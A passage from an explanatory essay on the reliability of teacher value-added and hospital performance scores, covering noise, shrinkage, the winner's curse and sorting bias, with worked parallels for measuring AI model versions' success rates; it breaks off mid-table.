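| 1 class of unlimited size | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 3 classes of 25 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.75 |
| 10 classes of 25 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.91 |

Three classes of 25 give a more reliable score than one class of 75 because the shocks to each class partly cancel out. Adding students to a single class never raises the reliability above 0.66.

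For an AI model, requests correspond to students and weeks to classes. Suppose the value added of a company's models has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and events such as a billing outage or a launch campaign typically move a model's success rate by another 2 points in a given week. At a 75% success rate, the variance from 10,000 requests is only 0.19, so one week's score has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 4 + 0.19), or 0.49. Reliability would rise only to 0.50 with a million requests in that week, but to 0.79 with four weeks of 10,000 requests each.

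These shocks only matter if they affect the models differently. If two models serve the same mix of customers in the same week, an outage will lower both success rates and leave the gap between them about the same. A launch campaign is a bigger problem because it usually brings many first-time users to only one model.

### Scores from one year to the next

If a teacher's value added stays the same, their scores from two different years share only that value added and any persistent bias. The correlation between the two years' scores then equals the reliability, so researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the sizes of the stable part and the noise.

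In *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) correlated mathematics teachers' value-added scores from one year to the next in five large Florida school districts. They left out teachers with fewer than 15 tested students in a year, because scores based on a handful of students were almost pure noise. The correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 for elementary school teachers and between 0.3 and 0.7 for middle school teachers, who teach several classes a day and so have more students.

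About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there again the next, and about a tenth had dropped to the bottom fifth. Moderate reliability produces this much movement. McCaffrey and colleagues calculate that with a reliability of 0.3, 32% of the teachers in the top or bottom fifth will stay there and 10% will move to the opposite end. With a reliability of 0.7, 56% will stay and only 1% will switch ends.

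Noise from individual students made up 30–60% of the variance in teachers' value-added scores for a single year. About half of the remaining variance was lasting for elementary school teachers, and about 70% was for middle school teachers. If student noise is 45% of the variance in elementary school teachers' scores, the lasting part is half of the remaining 55%, or about 28% of the total.

The remaining variation is shared by whole classes but doesn't last. Part of it may be real, since teachers have better and worse years. McCaffrey and colleagues found that changes in teachers' experience, degrees or recent training explained less than 1% of it in elementary schools and 2–7% in middle schools. The researchers still thought the variation appeared to reflect true changes in performance, partly because workers in other jobs vary about as much. For example, the weekly output of textile workers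 paid by the piece correlated at about 0.9 from one week to the next, but at about 0.55 over longer periods.

Averaging over years makes scores much more reliable. The average reliability of a two-year score was 0.45 for elementary school teachers and 0.56 for middle school teachers, about one and a half times that of a single year. A third year would raise these figures to about 0.55 and 0.66. However, a teacher who has recently improved or got worse will have an outdated score. This problem may be greater for AI companies, which often replace a model within months. Data on the previous version will reduce the noise in the new version's score, but they describe a different model.

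A higher year-to-year correlation can be a sign of persistent bias rather than a better measure. In the example with one class of 25, suppose sorting adds a bias with a standard deviation of 0.1 that recurs every year and is unrelated to value added. The reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the share of the variance that comes from value added falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found that North Carolina schools' average test scores had a year-to-year correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for their students' average gains. The unadjusted scores are more stable largely because schools draw students from the same neighbourhoods every year.

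McCaffrey and colleagues suspect a milder form of this in some value-added models. Models that estimated the weight on last year's test score gave higher year-to-year correlations than gain-score models, by 0.10–0.14 in elementary schools and about 0.23 in middle schools, though both had nearly the same amount of student noise. The true differences between teachers can't depend on the researcher's choice of model, so they attribute the extra stability to some teachers always getting the better students, in ways that a single earlier test score doesn't capture. This is plausible but not certain, because gain scores are biased against teachers with high-scoring students. If those tend to be the better teachers, the bias would hide some of the real differences.

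### Decisions about individual teachers

How much this noise matters depends on whether one cares about a policy's average result or about each person it affects. McCaffrey and colleagues considered a rule that gives tenure only to the top 60% of teachers. The resulting improvement in the average teacher is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability, so low reliability reduces it less than proportionally. With one year of scores, a district would get 53% of the improvement possible with perfect information for elementary school teachers, and 62% for middle school teachers. With two years, it would get about two-thirds and three-quarters. McCaffrey and colleagues add that even perfect information would raise average achievement by only about 0.04 standard deviations, so persistent bias in the scores probably matters more than their instability.

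Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimate that a system that compares individual teachers with the average has an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

An error here means flagging a teacher who is truly average or missing one who truly differs from the average by a set amount. Suppose the school wants to find teachers whose value added is 0.11 standard deviations below average, which is worse than about 78% of their colleagues, and puts the cutoff halfway, at −0.055. In the example above, the noise in a one-class score has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. An average teacher will then fall below the cutoff 35% of the time, and a teacher at −0.11 will land above it equally often. With three classes, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.08, and each error occurs about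 25% of the time.

A school could lower the cutoff to protect average teachers, but it would then overlook more weak ones. Only more data reduces both kinds of error. Getting both error rates down to 10% in this example would take about eleven classes, or about eleven years for an elementary school teacher with one class a year.

These figures apply to teachers who are exactly average or exactly the set distance from average, not to all teachers. Many teachers are much further from average, and chance rarely puts them on the wrong side of the cutoff. Schochet and Chiang put the overall rates of false positives and false negatives at about 20% with one year of data and 10% with three.

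A company choosing between AI models can mostly rely on their average results. If two models are nearly equal, the company loses very little by picking the worse one. If one is much better, it will rarely fail to score higher on average because of chance.

### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

Noise affects average gains more in small schools than in large ones. From 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains each year. Kane and Staiger sorted the state's elementary schools into ten groups by size. Over four years, 27.7% of schools in the smallest group made the top 25 at least once, compared with 1.2% in the largest group.

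Average gains did not differ significantly by school size, so the small schools at the top of the ranking are not evidence that small schools teach better. The variance in average gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest, which put small schools at both ends of the ranking. The state sent assistance teams to its worst-performing schools, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%. Large schools had little chance of an award however hard their teachers worked. Kane and Staiger suggest ranking schools only against others of similar size, or setting the threshold for a reward near the middle of the distribution.

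The same thing will happen if a company ranks its AI model's performance by type of task or by customer. The best and worst results will mostly come from rare tasks and small customers. Those results will mostly be due to luck, so an engineer will learn little from studying them.

Rankings by improvement are even noisier. The difference between two years' scores contains the noise of both years, while most of the lasting differences between schools cancel out. Kane and Staiger estimated the noise from the correlation between successive changes in a school's score. If scores were pure noise, a lucky second year would make the first change look good and the next look bad, so the correlation would be −0.5. If changes were permanent, it would be zero. For average gains in North Carolina, it was −0.45, which implies that about 90% of the variance in the changes was temporary.

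In 1999, Provincetown improved more on the state tests than anywhere else in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* published a long article on how its schools had changed their teaching. Just 22 students had taken the test, a fact that appeared only in the detailed table of results. An AI team that credits last week's jump in its success rate to that week's change in instructions may also be mistaking noise for an effect. The team can run Kane and Staiger's test on its weekly figures, preferably from a period when nobody changed the model.

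Rules that require success on several noisy measures at once can penalise almost every school even when results are improving overall. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal school law, would have penalised schools that did not improve in both reading and mathematics every year. Fewer than 2% of North Carolina's schools improved in both subjects five years in a row, although the share of students proficient in mathematics rose from 55% to 70% statewide.

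California gave awards only to schools where every sizeable ethnic or low-income group met its target. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin for each group and paying only the schools that get heads every time. Among the smallest schools, diverse schools were little more than half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though their students' overall scores had grown slightly more. Similarly, if a company refuses to release a new model version when its score drops at all in any of ten user groups, a version exactly as good as the old one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

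### Teachers' apparent effects on height

In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) tested value-added models on students' height, which teachers cannot affect. New York City's public schools measure height every year as part of a fitness assessment. Bitler and colleagues used records of more than 360,000 students from 2007 to 2010 to score the teachers of fourth and fifth graders. The model predicted each child's height from the previous year's height, age, sex, ethnicity and the other characteristics that such models normally include, and adjusted for the number of days between the two measurements. As with test scores, they credited the residuals to the teacher.

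The teachers appeared to have large effects on height. Fourth graders whose teacher was one standard deviation better than average at "raising height" ended the year 0.22 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of an inch, taller than predicted. The same kind of model gave effects of 0.29 in mathematics and 0.26 in English. Comparing teachers only with others in the same school reduced the height effect to 0.17. Bitler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a national survey in which trained staff had measured younger children's height.

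Sorting probably doesn't explain this. If some teachers regularly got children who were about to grow, those teachers' height scores would be high every year. But the correlation between a teacher's height scores in successive years was between −0.17 and 0.01, compared with between 0.44 and 0.59 for mathematics. Schools also didn't seem to group children by height. About 65% of schools had fourth-grade classes that differed systematically in earlier mathematics scores, but only 10% had classes that differed systematically in earlier height. Bitler and colleagues can't rule out sorting on something unrecorded, but such sorting would have to change direction from year to year.

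Chance differences between individual students are too small to explain teachers' apparent effects on height. When Bitler and colleagues randomly reassigned students to teachers 499 times, the apparent effects had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06, about a quarter of what they found in the real classes. The rest is a class shock, something that affects the recorded height of a whole class in one year and doesn't follow the teacher into the next. Bitler and colleagues don't identify the cause, but perhaps some gym teachers measured a class in shoes or used a badly set scale.

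Most of the models that Bitler and colleagues tested have no separate term for class shocks, and this omission alone can produce apparent teacher effects where none exist. In the example with one class of 25, teachers' scores have a variance of 0.0396. An analyst who subtracts only the student noise of 0.01 will attribute the remaining 0.0296 to teachers. The estimated standard deviation of value added will then be 0.17 instead of 0.14, and the estimated reliability of the scores will be 0.75 instead of 0.50. If true value added is zero, as it is for height, class shocks alone will lead the analyst to report teacher effects with a standard deviation of 0.1.

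When Bitler and colleagues used models that separate class shocks from lasting effects, the effect on height fell to zero. One version, which lets teachers' effects drift over time, left 0.06 in fourth grade and 0.03 in fifth, no more than random reassignment had produced. In mathematics, the effect for fourth graders fell from 0.29 to between 0.16 and 0.20. The study suggests that a common type of model considerably exaggerates teachers' effect on test scores, but it does not show that teachers have no effect. Bitler and colleagues note that school districts rarely use the better models, partly because these need several years of data and districts want a score for the current year.

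Height is a placebo outcome, one that the teacher cannot influence. If a model finds an effect on a placebo outcome, something other than teaching is affecting the scores. Finding no effect would be much weaker evidence that the scores are sound. If schools group children by mathematics results but not by height, mathematics scores could have a large persistent bias even when height scores have none. The size of the shocks also doesn't carry over from one outcome to another, since a badly set scale affects height measurements but not mathematics tests.

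The study does weaken McCaffrey and colleagues' interpretation of the changes that whole classes share. If whole classes' results for height can vary from year to year, some of the yearly variation in their mathematics results probably has little to do with the teacher either.

AI companies could run the same check with little effort. A company whose assistants answer questions about late parcels could score them on whether each parcel had left the warehouse before the conversation began, which no assistant can affect. If the assistants' scores still differ by more than random reassignment of the conversations would produce, either shocks or sorting must be responsible, and scores from later weeks will help the company tell which.

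### Rare outcomes in hospitals and AI

A hospital has far more patients than a teacher has students, but many of the outcomes that matter most in surgery are rare. *A comprehensive evaluation of statistical reliability in ACS NSQIP profiling models* examined 137 models that the American College of Surgeons' quality programme uses to compare hospitals. The median reliability was 0.91 for complications across all operations and 0.005 for wound infections after hip replacement. The study's threshold for acceptable reliability was 0.40, which 98% of hospitals reached for complications across all operations and none reached for deaths after the removal of part or all of the pancreas.

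For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance for one patient is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the outcome. Suppose a hospital performs 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, and hospitals' true death rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The standard deviation due to chance in one hospital's yearly rate is then 1.4 points, nearly three times that of the true rates, and the reliability is 0.11. To reach 0.40, the hospital would need about 520 operations, or more than five years of data, and its surgeons may change in that time.

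Positive reactions to AI messages are rarer still. Users of Meta's assistant can mark a message with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version gets more hearts than the old one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' true rates, the number of independent messages needed for each version is

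> messages per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). If the new version raises the rate by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, the test needs about 230,000 messages per version. For a 9.7% rise, it needs about 1.7 million. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of messages needed.

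Han and colleagues measured rises of exactly these sizes for two new versions, using a million messages for each. The 28% rise was far larger than chance would be likely to produce. For the 9.7% rise, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.7% to 19%, so the true improvement could have been anything from negligible to about twice the reported figure. A test of this size would miss a real improvement of 9.7% about 44% of the time.

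These calculations treat every message as independent. But Han and colleagues randomly assigned users, not messages, and some users probably give hearts much more readily than others. A user who sends many messages is like a class with many students, because further messages from the same person do not average out that person's habits. If each user sends *m* messages and the correlation between two messages from the same user is *r*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

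> 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten messages per user and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is 1.18, just enough to make the 9.7% rise statistically insignificant. The 28% rise would remain significant even with a factor of almost 9. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the uncertainty from differences between users instead of between messages.

A single reaction contains very little information about the message that received it. Suppose a message is equally likely to have come from the old version or the new one, which gets 28% more hearts. If the user gives it a heart, the probability that it came from the new version rises to 56%. If the user doesn't, which happens about 999 times in 1,000, the probability falls to 49.99%.

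## What shrinkage corrects and what it leaves

A teacher with a very high score has usually been lucky as well as good, so the best guess at their value added is between the score and the average. Shrinkage moves each score towards the average, and moves noisy scores further. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, divides the process into three steps. The analyst estimates each teacher's score and its standard error, then estimates how much true value added varies across teachers, and then uses that variation to adjust each score.

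### The shrunken estimate

Suppose the true value added of a company's model versions follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Each version's score *y* is its true value added *θ* plus normal noise with variance *s*². A guess at *θ* can be implausible because it is far from the score or because it is far from what versions are usually like. In the normal model, the most probable *θ* is the one that minimises

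> (*y* − *θ*)² / *s*² + (*θ* − *μ*)² / *σ*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (*y* − *θ*) / *s*² = (*θ* − *μ*) / *σ*², and solving for *θ* gives

> shrunken estimate = *μ* + [*σ*² / (*σ*² + *s*²)] × (*y* − *μ*)

The fraction in square brackets is the reliability of the score if there is no persistent bias. The remaining uncertainty about *θ* has variance *σ*²*s*² / (*σ*² + *s*²).

For example, suppose versions succeed on about 50% of requests, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 200 yes-or-no outcomes, the noise variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 200, or 12.5 squared percentage points.

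| Outcomes | Noise variance | Reliability | A raw lead of 4 points shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.125 | 0.89 | 3.6 |

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. If one version leads the average by 6 points on 200 outcomes and another leads by 1 point on 20,000, shrinkage reduces the first lead to 0.44 points and the second to 0.89. If every version had the same number of outcomes, shrinkage would multiply all the leads by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. This may be one reason some studies that Koedel and colleagues cite found that shrinking teachers' scores did little to improve their accuracy.

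The mean *μ* is easy to estimate from the average score. The variance of the raw scores overstates *σ*² because it includes noise, so Walters subtracts the noise:

> estimated *σ*² = average of [(score − mean score)² − squared standard error]

Among 46 Boston middle schools, raw value-added scores in mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.221, and the average squared standard error was 0.010. The estimated standard deviation of true value added was therefore √(0.221² − 0.010), or 0.197. The shrunken scores had a standard deviation of 0.180, so they understate the differences between schools, while the raw scores exaggerate them. Walters estimates that shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 36%.

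The scores will shrink too little if their standard errors leave out shocks that affect a whole class or a whole week, as with teachers' apparent effects on height.

The estimate of *σ*² can be very noisy if there are few versions. With *J* equally tested versions, its standard error is about √(2/*J*) × (*σ*² + *s*²). If the true *σ*² is 1, the standard error for 20 versions with 200 outcomes each is 4.3, so the company could not tell whether its versions were all the same or differed with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 20,000 outcomes each, the standard error falls to 0.36.

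The formula is useful even if true value added doesn't follow a normal distribution. Charles Stein and Willard James proved that a version of it gives estimates with a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are, when there are at least three scores with normally distributed noise of equal variance. Walters notes that the result surprised statisticians and that some resisted it.

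The guarantee covers only the total error across the group. In the example with 20,000 outcomes, shrinkage increases the expected error for any version whose true value added is more than about 1.5 points from the average, which is about one version in seven. This matters little to a company that wants good estimates overall. An outstanding teacher has more reason to object, because the method systematically underrates such teachers to make the scores more accurate on average.

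### Quality that changes over time

The formula above does not account for drift in value added. Chetty and colleagues found that in elementary school mathematics, the correlation between the average residuals of a teacher's classes was 0.43 for classes one year apart and 0.25 for classes seven years apart, after which it stopped falling. Part of a teacher's effect therefore seems to be permanent, while the rest fades over several years.

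Chetty and colleagues weight past years to account for both noise and drift. If there is only one past year, its weight is the correlation between that year's results and this year's. A teacher whose class was 0.20 above its baseline last year has a predicted value added of 0.086 this year, or 0.05 if that result is seven years old.

With two past years, let *r*₁ be the correlation between results one year apart and *r*₂ the correlation between results two years apart. The weights are

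> last year: (*r*₁ − *r*₁*r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁²)
>
> the year before: (*r*₂ − *r*₁²) / (1 − *r*₁²)

If *r*₁ is 0.43 and *r*₂ is, say, 0.35, last year gets a weight of 0.34 and the year before gets 0.20. Without drift, both correlations would be 0.43 and each year would get 0.30.

A frequently updated AI model raises the same issue, except that its quality changes in steps. The same kind of weights can combine the old version's record with the new one's. Suppose the value added of successive versions has a correlation of 0.8, the old version has 20,000 outcomes, the new one has 1,000, and the other numbers are as before. The best prediction for the new version gives a weight of 0.61 to the old version's score and only 0.15 to the new version's. Once the new version also has 20,000 outcomes, the weights are 0.16 for the old version's score and 0.78 for the new version's.

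These weights can hide a severe drop in quality. If the old version was 2 points above average and the new one is 5 points below average on its first 1,000 requests, the formula still puts the new version 0.5 points above average. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall, since the noise in the new score has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But under the normal model, a large change in true quality is even less likely, because most updates change it by less than a point. An engineer who knows that updates sometimes break things should look for a fault. Walters also describes methods that estimate the whole shape of the distribution instead of assuming a normal one, which shrink extreme scores less when extreme cases do occur.

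### Choosing the best of many versions

When a company tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score, that version will usually do worse later than it did in the test. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs because the winner was probably lucky in the test, and that luck won't last.

If the company tests *k* versions equally, the winner's expected leads over the average version are

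> raw lead = *c* × *σ* / √reliability
>
> true lead = *c* × *σ* × √reliability

where *c* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The square root is the same one that McCaffrey and colleagues found in the gains from selective tenure. Dividing one lead by the other shows that the raw lead is too large by a factor of one over the reliability, which is exactly what shrinkage removes.

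The table shows what a company would get from 20,000 test outcomes in total, divided equally among the versions.

| Versions tested | Outcomes for each | Winner's expected raw lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 200 | 9.2 points | 0.7 points |

The winner from a hundred versions looks by far the most impressive, but it is a worse choice than the winners from smaller sets. The company would do better to test ten or twenty versions more thoroughly.

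Shrinkage corrects for the winner's curse only if the company counts every version it tried. If engineers delete the failures and calculate the mean from the remaining versions, the winner's score shrinks towards a mean that is too high. A simpler precaution is to test the winner again on new requests. For cases where a second test is impossible, Walters points to methods by Andrews and colleagues that correct the top score for the bias from selecting the highest scorer.

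The same arithmetic applies to hiring and firing teachers. In elementary school mathematics, Chetty and colleagues estimate that true value added has a standard deviation of 0.163, while the standard deviation of their shrunken estimates is 0.116. If sorting does not bias the estimates, a school that raises its teachers' estimated value added by one standard deviation of the estimates can expect its students' scores to rise by 0.116.

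Shrinkage also helps when researchers use the scores to explain something else. Suppose a company wants to know whether versions with higher value added keep more customers. If the scores' reliability is 0.29, regressing customer retention on the raw scores will give only 29% of the true slope, and using shrunken scores corrects this. But when the score is the outcome, as when the company asks whether larger models have higher value added, raw scores give the right slope on average and shrunken scores give only 29% of it.

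### Bias that recurs

Shrinkage reduces the effect of noise by relying on noise not recurring across measurements, so the formula counts persistent bias as quality.

Suppose value added and persistent bias are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. Lasting differences then have a variance of 2, and with 20,000 outcomes per version, noise has a variance of 0.125. A company that treats all the lasting variance as value added will shrink a lead of 4 points to 3.8, but the best estimate of the value added is 1.9. With unlimited outcomes, the company would leave the lead at 4 points, but the best estimate would be 2.

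To choose the right amount of shrinkage, the company needs to know how large the bias tends to be. Walters shows how to estimate this from school lotteries like Boston's, by calculating the variance of the gap between schools' ordinary scores and their lottery-based ones, then subtracting the part due to noise. The company could use A/B tests on a sample of versions in place of the lotteries.

### Low-volume hospitals

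When a hospital has few patients, its shrunken death rate depends almost entirely on the average it shrinks towards. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has published hospitals' death rates on its Hospital Compare website using a model that shrank every rate towards the national average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* notes that some small hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so the model put all their rates close to that average. The paper asks whether this is "a discovery or an assumption".

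*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) points out that this would be a surprising discovery, because studies have fairly consistently found higher death rates at low-volume hospitals, even after adjusting for patients' risks. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) had already concluded that Medicare's model underestimated how poorly these hospitals typically perform, and recommended adding hospital volume to it.

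The choice of which average to shrink towards can matter a lot. Suppose the national death rate is 15%, low-volume hospitals average 18%, and true rates within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. If 4 of a small hospital's 20 patients die, its observed rate is 20%, with a reliability of only about 0.06. Shrinking that rate towards the national average gives 15.3%, while shrinking it towards the low-volume average gives 18.1%.

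A committee of statisticians answered this and other criticisms in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report funded by Medicare's administrators. It defended shrinkage because the raw rates of very small hospitals are weak evidence of their quality. But the committee made it a top priority to evaluate shrinkage toward averages that depend on a hospital's characteristics, such as its size and whether it is rural. It added that the number of deaths expected at a hospital should depend only on its patients, not on these characteristics. Otherwise a group of hospitals with poor care would have a lower standard to meet.

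The committee was more cautious about using the number of times a hospital performs a particular procedure. Practice may improve care, but poor results may also drive patients away, and low volume may mean the model has not fully adjusted for how sick the patients are. Ash and colleagues thought that volume from earlier years would probably avoid the problem and was worth exploring.

Both sides accept that one national average may be wrong for small hospitals. Whether to include volume in the prediction depends largely on how the scores will be used. A patient choosing a hospital wants the best prediction, and including volume improves it, whatever the reason volume is related to outcomes. If Medicare paid hospitals by the same prediction, an excellent small hospital would lose money because other small hospitals had done badly.

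Walters found a similar benefit in Boston from shrinking towards a more specific average. Charter schools there, which are publicly funded but run outside the school district, had value added about 0.29 standard deviations higher than district schools. Shrinking each school's estimate towards the average for its own type reduced the squared error by 47%, compared with 36% when all schools were shrunk towards a single average.

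Rare tasks pose the same problem for an AI company that low-volume hospitals pose for hospital ratings. A coding assistant will get few requests in an obscure programming language, and its training data probably included little code in that language. If the company shrinks the assistant's success rate in that language towards the average for all languages, the assistant will look close to average where it is likely to be weakest.

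### Decisions and rankings

Shrinkage makes a school or hospital less likely to be wrongly classified as bad, but more likely to be missed when it is bad. In *Quality of Quality Measurement*, Glance, Li and Dick (2016) simulated hospitals of known quality to test how often models with and without shrinkage classified them correctly. With very many cases, both were highly accurate at finding very bad hospitals. With few cases, models with shrinkage missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals and models without it missed 65.3%, according to the trade publication OR Manager (2016). But of the hospitals that the models without shrinkage classified as low-quality, 38.9% were actually average, compared with 5.3% for the models with shrinkage.

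A regulator who worries more about missing bad hospitals can still use shrinkage. Walters shows that the best rule is to act when the probability that a hospital is below the acceptable standard reaches 1 / (1 + *ξ*), where *ξ* is how many times worse it is to miss a bad hospital than to wrongly accuse a good one.

The rule can lead to different decisions about two versions of an AI model with the same shrunken score. Suppose a company wants to withdraw versions that are more than 1 point below average, and two versions have shrunken scores of −0.5. In the running example, the probability that a version is that bad is 30% if it has 200 outcomes and 7% if it has 20,000. If keeping a bad version does four times as much harm as withdrawing an acceptable one, the threshold is 20%, and the company should withdraw only the version with 200 outcomes. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the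 threshold is 50%, and it should keep both.

How to rank versions depends on the purpose of the ranking as well as the best estimate of each version's quality. The lightly tested version's estimate shrank from 6 points to 0.44, and the heavily tested version's shrank from 1 point to 0.89. The heavily tested version is the better one to release today because its expected quality is higher. But its chance of being more than 2 points above average is about 0.04%, compared with 5% for the lightly tested version. A company looking for an exceptional version should therefore test the lightly tested one next.

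Even the claim that the heavily tested version is better has only a 67% chance of being right. Walters and two co-authors dealt with this problem when they graded large American employers on racial discrimination in hiring. Their method counts a loss of 1 for each pair in the wrong order, a gain of *λ* for each pair in the right order, and nothing for a tie. Ranking one of two employers above the other is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 / (1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 1, any probability over 50% is enough. With *λ* = 0.25, it has to exceed 80%, so the two versions in the example would get the same grade. A few broad grades can therefore reflect the uncertainty better than a full ranking, though ranking two versions in the wrong order matters little if they are almost equally good.

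### When the amount of data depends on quality

The standard shrinkage formula assumes that noisy scores and precise scores come from cases of the same average quality. Walters gives several reasons to doubt this. Teachers improve with experience and weak teachers tend to leave early, so there is more data on good teachers. There is also more data on better hospitals, because they attract more patients.

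Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied the problem in the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how well children from poor families do as adults by the US neighbourhood where they grew up. Neighbourhoods with few poor children have noisy estimates, and poor children who grow up there tend to do better. Standard shrinkage moves these estimates the most, towards an average that is too low for them. For a few of the outcomes Chen examined, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken scores gave worse results than choosing by raw scores.

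Chen's method, CLOSE, lets the average and spread of true quality vary with the standard error. In simulations based on the Atlas, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for all 15 outcomes, while standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some. When Chen used the methods to select neighbourhoods, the median improvement of CLOSE over standard shrinkage was 3.2 times the improvement of standard shrinkage over raw scores. The problem was less serious for the outcome that a housing programme in Seattle had used, where standard shrinkage still did better than raw scores.

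AI versions with few outcomes could be better or worse on average than those with many. Some have few outcomes because they are new, and new versions may be better than old ones. If they average 1 point higher, the version with a raw lead of 6 points on 200 outcomes shrinks to 1.4 instead of 0.44, and moves above the version with 20,000 outcomes. Others may have few outcomes because the company withdrew them after a bad start. If such versions average 1 point below the rest, the same lead shrinks to −0.5.

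A company can check for this by regressing its versions' raw scores on the logarithm of their standard errors. Walters found no clear relationship for the Boston schools, where the slope was 0.246 with a standard error of 0.231. In the data on employers, the slope was 0.034 with a standard error of 0.005, so the standard formula would have been unsuitable.

When outcomes are yes-or-no, the noise in a success rate depends on the true rate. If a version succeeds on all of its first 50 requests, the usual estimate of its noise variance is zero, so the shrinkage formula leaves its perfect score unchanged. Walters suggests replacing each success rate with the arcsine of its square root, which has a variance of about 1 / (4*n) after *n* outcomes, whatever the true rate is. The perfect score then shrinks by the same proportion as any other score from 50 requests.

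## Whether baselines remove the sorting of students to teachers

Neither more data nor shrinkage removes the persistent bias that comes from sorting. Principals sort students among teachers, parents lobby for the teachers they prefer, and some schools group children by ability. Economists have tested in several ways whether the baseline accounts for all of this sorting, and their estimates of the remaining bias range from almost none to a moderate amount.

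### Teachers who seem to affect the past

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what students learned in fourth grade, so a value-added model that scores fifth-grade teachers on their students' fourth-grade gains should find no differences beyond chance. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein ran this test on North Carolina data with three widely used models, and all three failed badly. Fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on fourth-grade gains.

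The result shows that schools do not form classes at random, even among students with the same latest score. Suppose two students both score 0.5 at the end of fourth grade, but one scored 0.5 the year before and the other scored −0.3. If the school puts students who have just improved into one fifth-grade teacher's class, the model will attribute their large fourth-grade gains to that teacher, who had not yet taught them.

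Whether this distorts the teacher's real score, for fifth grade, is a separate matter. A baseline built on the fourth-grade score predicts the same result for both students. That is a mistake only if the third-grade score says something more about fifth grade. If each point on the third-grade test adds, say, 0.1 to the expected result, the student who improved should do 0.08 worse than the other, and a whole class of such students would lower the teacher's score by 0.08. If the third-grade score adds nothing, the teacher loses nothing, though the model would still fail Rothstein's test. In general,

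> bias in a teacher's score = how much the class differs in something the baseline omits × how much that thing affects this year's result

where both parts compare students with the same baseline. A failed test shows that classes differ in their past gains. It doesn't show how much those gains matter for this year's result, so it can't give the size of the bias.

Sorting students by past gains seems to cause little bias by itself. Chetty and colleagues point out that Rothstein's estimates hardly changed when the baseline included scores from two years earlier, and they found the same in their data. Rothstein's larger worry was that schools that sort students by past gains may also sort them by unrecorded traits, such as motivation.

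Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, simulated 200 schools with four teachers each to see when the test gives the wrong answer. In one simulation, schools formed classes partly by students' scores from two years before, which had no further effect on results. The test showed teachers having impossible effects on their students' past scores, with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with about 0.13 when schools formed classes at random. Yet the teachers' estimated and true effects correlated at 0.99, after allowing for estimation error. The value-added model also failed the test when schools kept classmates together from one year to the next, even when they then gave each class a teacher at random.

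The test can also miss serious bias. In another simulation, schools sorted students on an unrecorded factor that affected this year's results but was unrelated to earlier ones. The test detected no bias, although the correlation between estimated and true effects fell to 0.60. Rothstein agrees that failing the test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a score to be biased.

### Forecast bias

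A more direct approach is to assign students to teachers at random and see whether the teachers' earlier scores predict the results. Let *λ* be the average gain in students' results from being in the class of a teacher scored one unit higher, when chance decides who gets which teacher. Then

> *λ* = covariance of true value added and score / variance of score
>
> forecast bias = 1 − *λ*

The scores here are already shrunk, so noise alone should not push *λ* below 1. If *λ* is 0.8, a teacher scored 0.10 above another will raise results by only 0.08 more on average, and the forecast bias is 20%.

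Forecast bias concerns averages, so it can be zero while individual teachers' scores are wrong. Suppose the principal of a school with four teachers gives the hardest children to the strongest teacher and the easiest to the weakest.

| Teacher | True value added | Persistent bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | 0 | +1 | +1 |
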